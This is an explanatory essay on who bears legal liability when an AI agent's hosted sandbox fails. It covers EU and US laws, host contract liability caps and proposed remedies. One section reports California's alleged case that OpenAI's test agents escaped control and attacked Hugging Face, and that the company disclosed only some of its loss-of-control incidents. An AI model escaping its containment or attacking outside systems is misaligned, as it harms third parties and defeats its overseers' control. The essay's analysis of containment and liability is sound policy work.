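The EU AI Act gives most of its duties to "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, according to the definition that accompanies *Article 25*. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. An agent developer is therefore usually a provider, and also a deployer if it uses the agent itself. A company that only rents out machines is normally neither. A managed agent platform is harder to classify, because a model and a ready-made agent loop may together count as an AI system.

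The Act's strictest rules, including its cybersecurity requirements, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These would normally include an agent that scores job applicants' CVs, but not one that checks for late parcels.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), this covers any such third party. A hosted sandbox looks like a service used in the system. But *Recital 88*, which explains the rule, refers to things the provider incorporates into its system, so a general-purpose host could argue that it only supplies the machine the system runs on. The European Commission's plans for 2026 included guidelines on this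 part of the Act, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

If the rule covers hosts, it gives the developer a legal basis for demanding information about the sandbox. It doesn't require hosts to offer any particular control or settle who is liable for a leak. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

Article 25 can also turn a customer into a provider. If a recruitment firm sets up a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A platform that counts as the original provider could therefore avoid this duty by including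 that restriction in its terms.

None of these supplier rules applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly. The parts of the Act that already apply, such as its bans on certain uses, set no containment standard for an ordinary agent.

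The amendment also lets regulators fine companies up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties to cooperate and to make written agreements. But this provision covers "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention component suppliers. It is therefore unclear whether a regulator could fine a host that is only a supplier.

### Product liability

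The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. *Software, digital products and AI*, a guide by the law firm Wolf Theiss, explains that the directive treats all software as a product, including AI systems and software used online. The agent's developer would therefore count as a manufacturer. A host might too, either because its sandbox is a software product or because it provides a "related service" that the agent needs to work. No court has applied these definitions to an agent's sandbox, because the directive's rules have not taken effect yet.

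If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. But it cannot do so if a related service or a missing update within its control caused the defect, according to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*.

The directive defines "control" more broadly than an engineer would. A manufacturer also has control when it authorises or consents to another company supplying a component. A developer that chose the host may therefore be legally in control of a service whose settings it can't change. This definition combines the first principle with the third.

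The directive wouldn't help the client in the example. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers damage to natural persons, not to companies. It also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. An agent that deleted someone's family photographs could lead to a claim, but one that leaked a business's customer list would not. The people on the list would have to rely on data protection law.

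Where the directive does apply, it could make a lawsuit easier for someone who can't see inside the sandbox. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* describes wider duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that ease the claimant's burden of proof. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person, but they can agree among themselves who finally pays, within limits set by national law.

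The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and member states must have national laws in place by December 9. In September, Baird (2026) counted three states that had finished and twelve more with draft laws. In a country that misses the deadline, people generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so the older national rules still matter there.

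### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for products that contain software. *Article 3* defines these products to include software sold separately and any "remote data processing" that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for its design.

A downloadable desktop agent would therefore normally fall under the Act, as would the developer's own cloud software that it depends on. An agent that people use only through a website may fall outside it. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that other EU laws govern such services, notably NIS2, a cybersecurity law that covers cloud providers.

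A general-purpose host is probably outside the Act even when a desktop agent runs its commands there. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) argues that the Act excludes cloud services not designed for the particular product. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which benefit from this reading, but the reading closely follows the Act's definition of remote data processing. The argument for exclusion would be weaker for a sandbox that a host builds specifically for one developer's agent.

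Most of the Act's requirements start on December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026. A developer may therefore already have to report an incident involving a flaw in its desktop agent.

| EU law | Position in early December 2026 | Does it cover the agent's developer? | Does it cover the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
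| AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk uses | Possibly, as a supplier |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after December 8, through national laws | Yes, for certain harm to people | Possibly, through its software or a related service |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; most others start in December 2027 | Yes, for products such as desktop agents | Probably not for general-purpose hosting; NIS2 covers cloud providers |

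### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large frontier developers to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

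Neither law covers a company merely for renting out sandboxes or building an agent on someone else's model. A host that trains frontier models can be covered, but only because of those models. SB 53's framework also concerns disasters, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and a leak of one client's records is far below that threshold. Neither law therefore gives the developer in the example any duties or any claim against the host. Ordinary contract, negligence and consumer protection law matter much more.

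### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its test agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and deliberately left out protections that its public models have. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

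California is suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

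OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told the Associated Press it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

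If they are true, OpenAI would be responsible under all three principles. It built the models, ran the research environment, decided which protections to remove and stood to gain from the results. A developer on a rented platform may have only stood to gain, by choosing to deploy an agent for profit, and may have relied on the host's description of the platform's isolation.

The legal claims differ too. California is acting for the public, so a limit on liability in OpenAI's customer contracts wouldn't restrict the state's claims. The client in the example would be suing over one private loss, which public nuisance law is poorly suited to address. The deception claim is more relevant to hosting, because a company that advertises stronger isolation than it provides might face a similar claim. However, California's suit concerns OpenAI's own testing and doesn't address the hosting of customers'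 agents.

### How a contract can leave the developer with the loss

When no specific law divides a loss between developer and host, their contract usually does. AWS's standard 2025 customer agreement limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid for the service involved over the previous 12 months. It also excluded lost profits and the value of the customer's data. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms set a similar limit of 12 months' fees and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits and data. Companies revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate their own, so a developer should check which terms currently apply.

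Both contracts also contained indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses when an outsider makes a claim. AWS and Anthropic each promised to defend customers against certain claims of intellectual property infringement, but these promises wouldn't cover a leak from a badly isolated sandbox. AWS's customers had to cover outsiders' claims arising from their use of the service, including activity under their accounts, and AWS's general limit on liability didn't apply to these payments. Anthropic's customers had a narrower duty to cover claims about the data they supplied and about use that broke Anthropic's rules.

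In another version of the example, the host is clearly at fault. It advertises a network filter, the developer configures it correctly, and the filter fails because of the host's mistake. The developer has paid the host 3,000 euros in fees over the past year.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The client claims its loss from the developer | The developer owes 200,000 euros |
| The developer claims from the host | The host owes at most 3,000 euros, or nothing if the contract excludes this kind of loss |
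| The developer's remaining loss | At least 197,000 euros |

An indemnity like AWS's could add to the developer's losses. If people named in the leaked records sued the host, the host might demand that the developer cover that claim too, because it arose from the developer's use of the service. Depending on the indemnity's wording and the governing law, the developer could have to pay for a failure it didn't cause and couldn't detect.

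Hosts have reasons to limit their liability. A host that earns a few thousand euros from a customer can't tell how valuable that customer's data is, and unlimited liability would make hosting more expensive for everyone. The developer knows the data's value and can buy insurance or limit its own liability to the client. But insurance may exclude this kind of loss, and limiting liability in the client's contract only moves the loss to the client, who has even less control.

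A low liability limit also weakens the host's reason to take precautions. In the earlier calculation, the host would spend 50 euros to avoid an expected loss of 2,000 euros. If its liability stops at 3,000 euros, its expected loss falls to 30 euros, which is less than the precaution costs. The risk of losing customers may still give it a reason to act, but only if customers would find out about a failure.

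Courts don't enforce every contractual limit on liability. California law, for example, doesn't let a contract excuse a party's own fraud. But a developer who relies on this rule has to prove fraud, which is much harder than showing that the documentation was wrong.

### Three possible remedies

One remedy would require every host to offer a minimum set of controls. Another would require hosts to disclose how their isolation works. A third would give developers a duty to choose a host that suits the task. The table shows how each would apply to the original example.

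| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum controls | The developer could have blocked the upload | Adds costs for hosts, and a fixed list may become outdated |
| Disclosure of isolation | Little, because the developer already knew the sandbox had failed | Helps only developers who understand and act on it |
| Duty to choose a suitable host | The developer would have had to move the agent or remove the records | Hard for small developers, and unfair if hosts hide gaps |

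A law on minimum controls should require results, not particular tools. Requiring every host to allow user namespaces would weaken the isolation between customers, and it would make no sense for V8 isolates or web pages. The law should instead require some way to limit where an agent can send data and to keep keys out of its reach. Vercel and Cloudflare already sell sandboxes with both, so this is technically realistic. The law should apply only to hosts that market their service for agents or untrusted code. Otherwise, a company that hosts simple websites would have to build controls that few of its customers need.

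Disclosure would have helped AgentCore's customers more than it would have helped the developer in the example. A useful disclosure would list the destinations that stay open in every network mode, each agent's default permissions, what survives between sessions, and how much notice customers get of changes. Hosts have good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret for a short time, since the details could help attackers. That concern is a poor reason to withhold a permanent design choice, such as access to the host's storage service. The AI Act's supplier rule could require some of this information, but only for high-risk systems and no earlier than December 2027.

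EU law already has versions of the third remedy. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that decide how personal data is used to hire only data processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to take due care when they include other companies' components. A similar duty for agent developers would be reasonable if it depended on the risk. A developer testing an agent on invented data could use almost any host, while one handling medical records would need evidence of network restrictions and clean sessions.

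Disclosure should come first, because a developer can't sensibly choose a host without knowing what it provides. If a false statement about isolation causes a loss, the host should be liable beyond the ordinary limit of a year's fees, even without proof of fraud. The developer would still be responsible for ignoring an accurate warning. Minimum controls would be most valuable for developers who have little bargaining power or whose employer or client has already chosen the platform.
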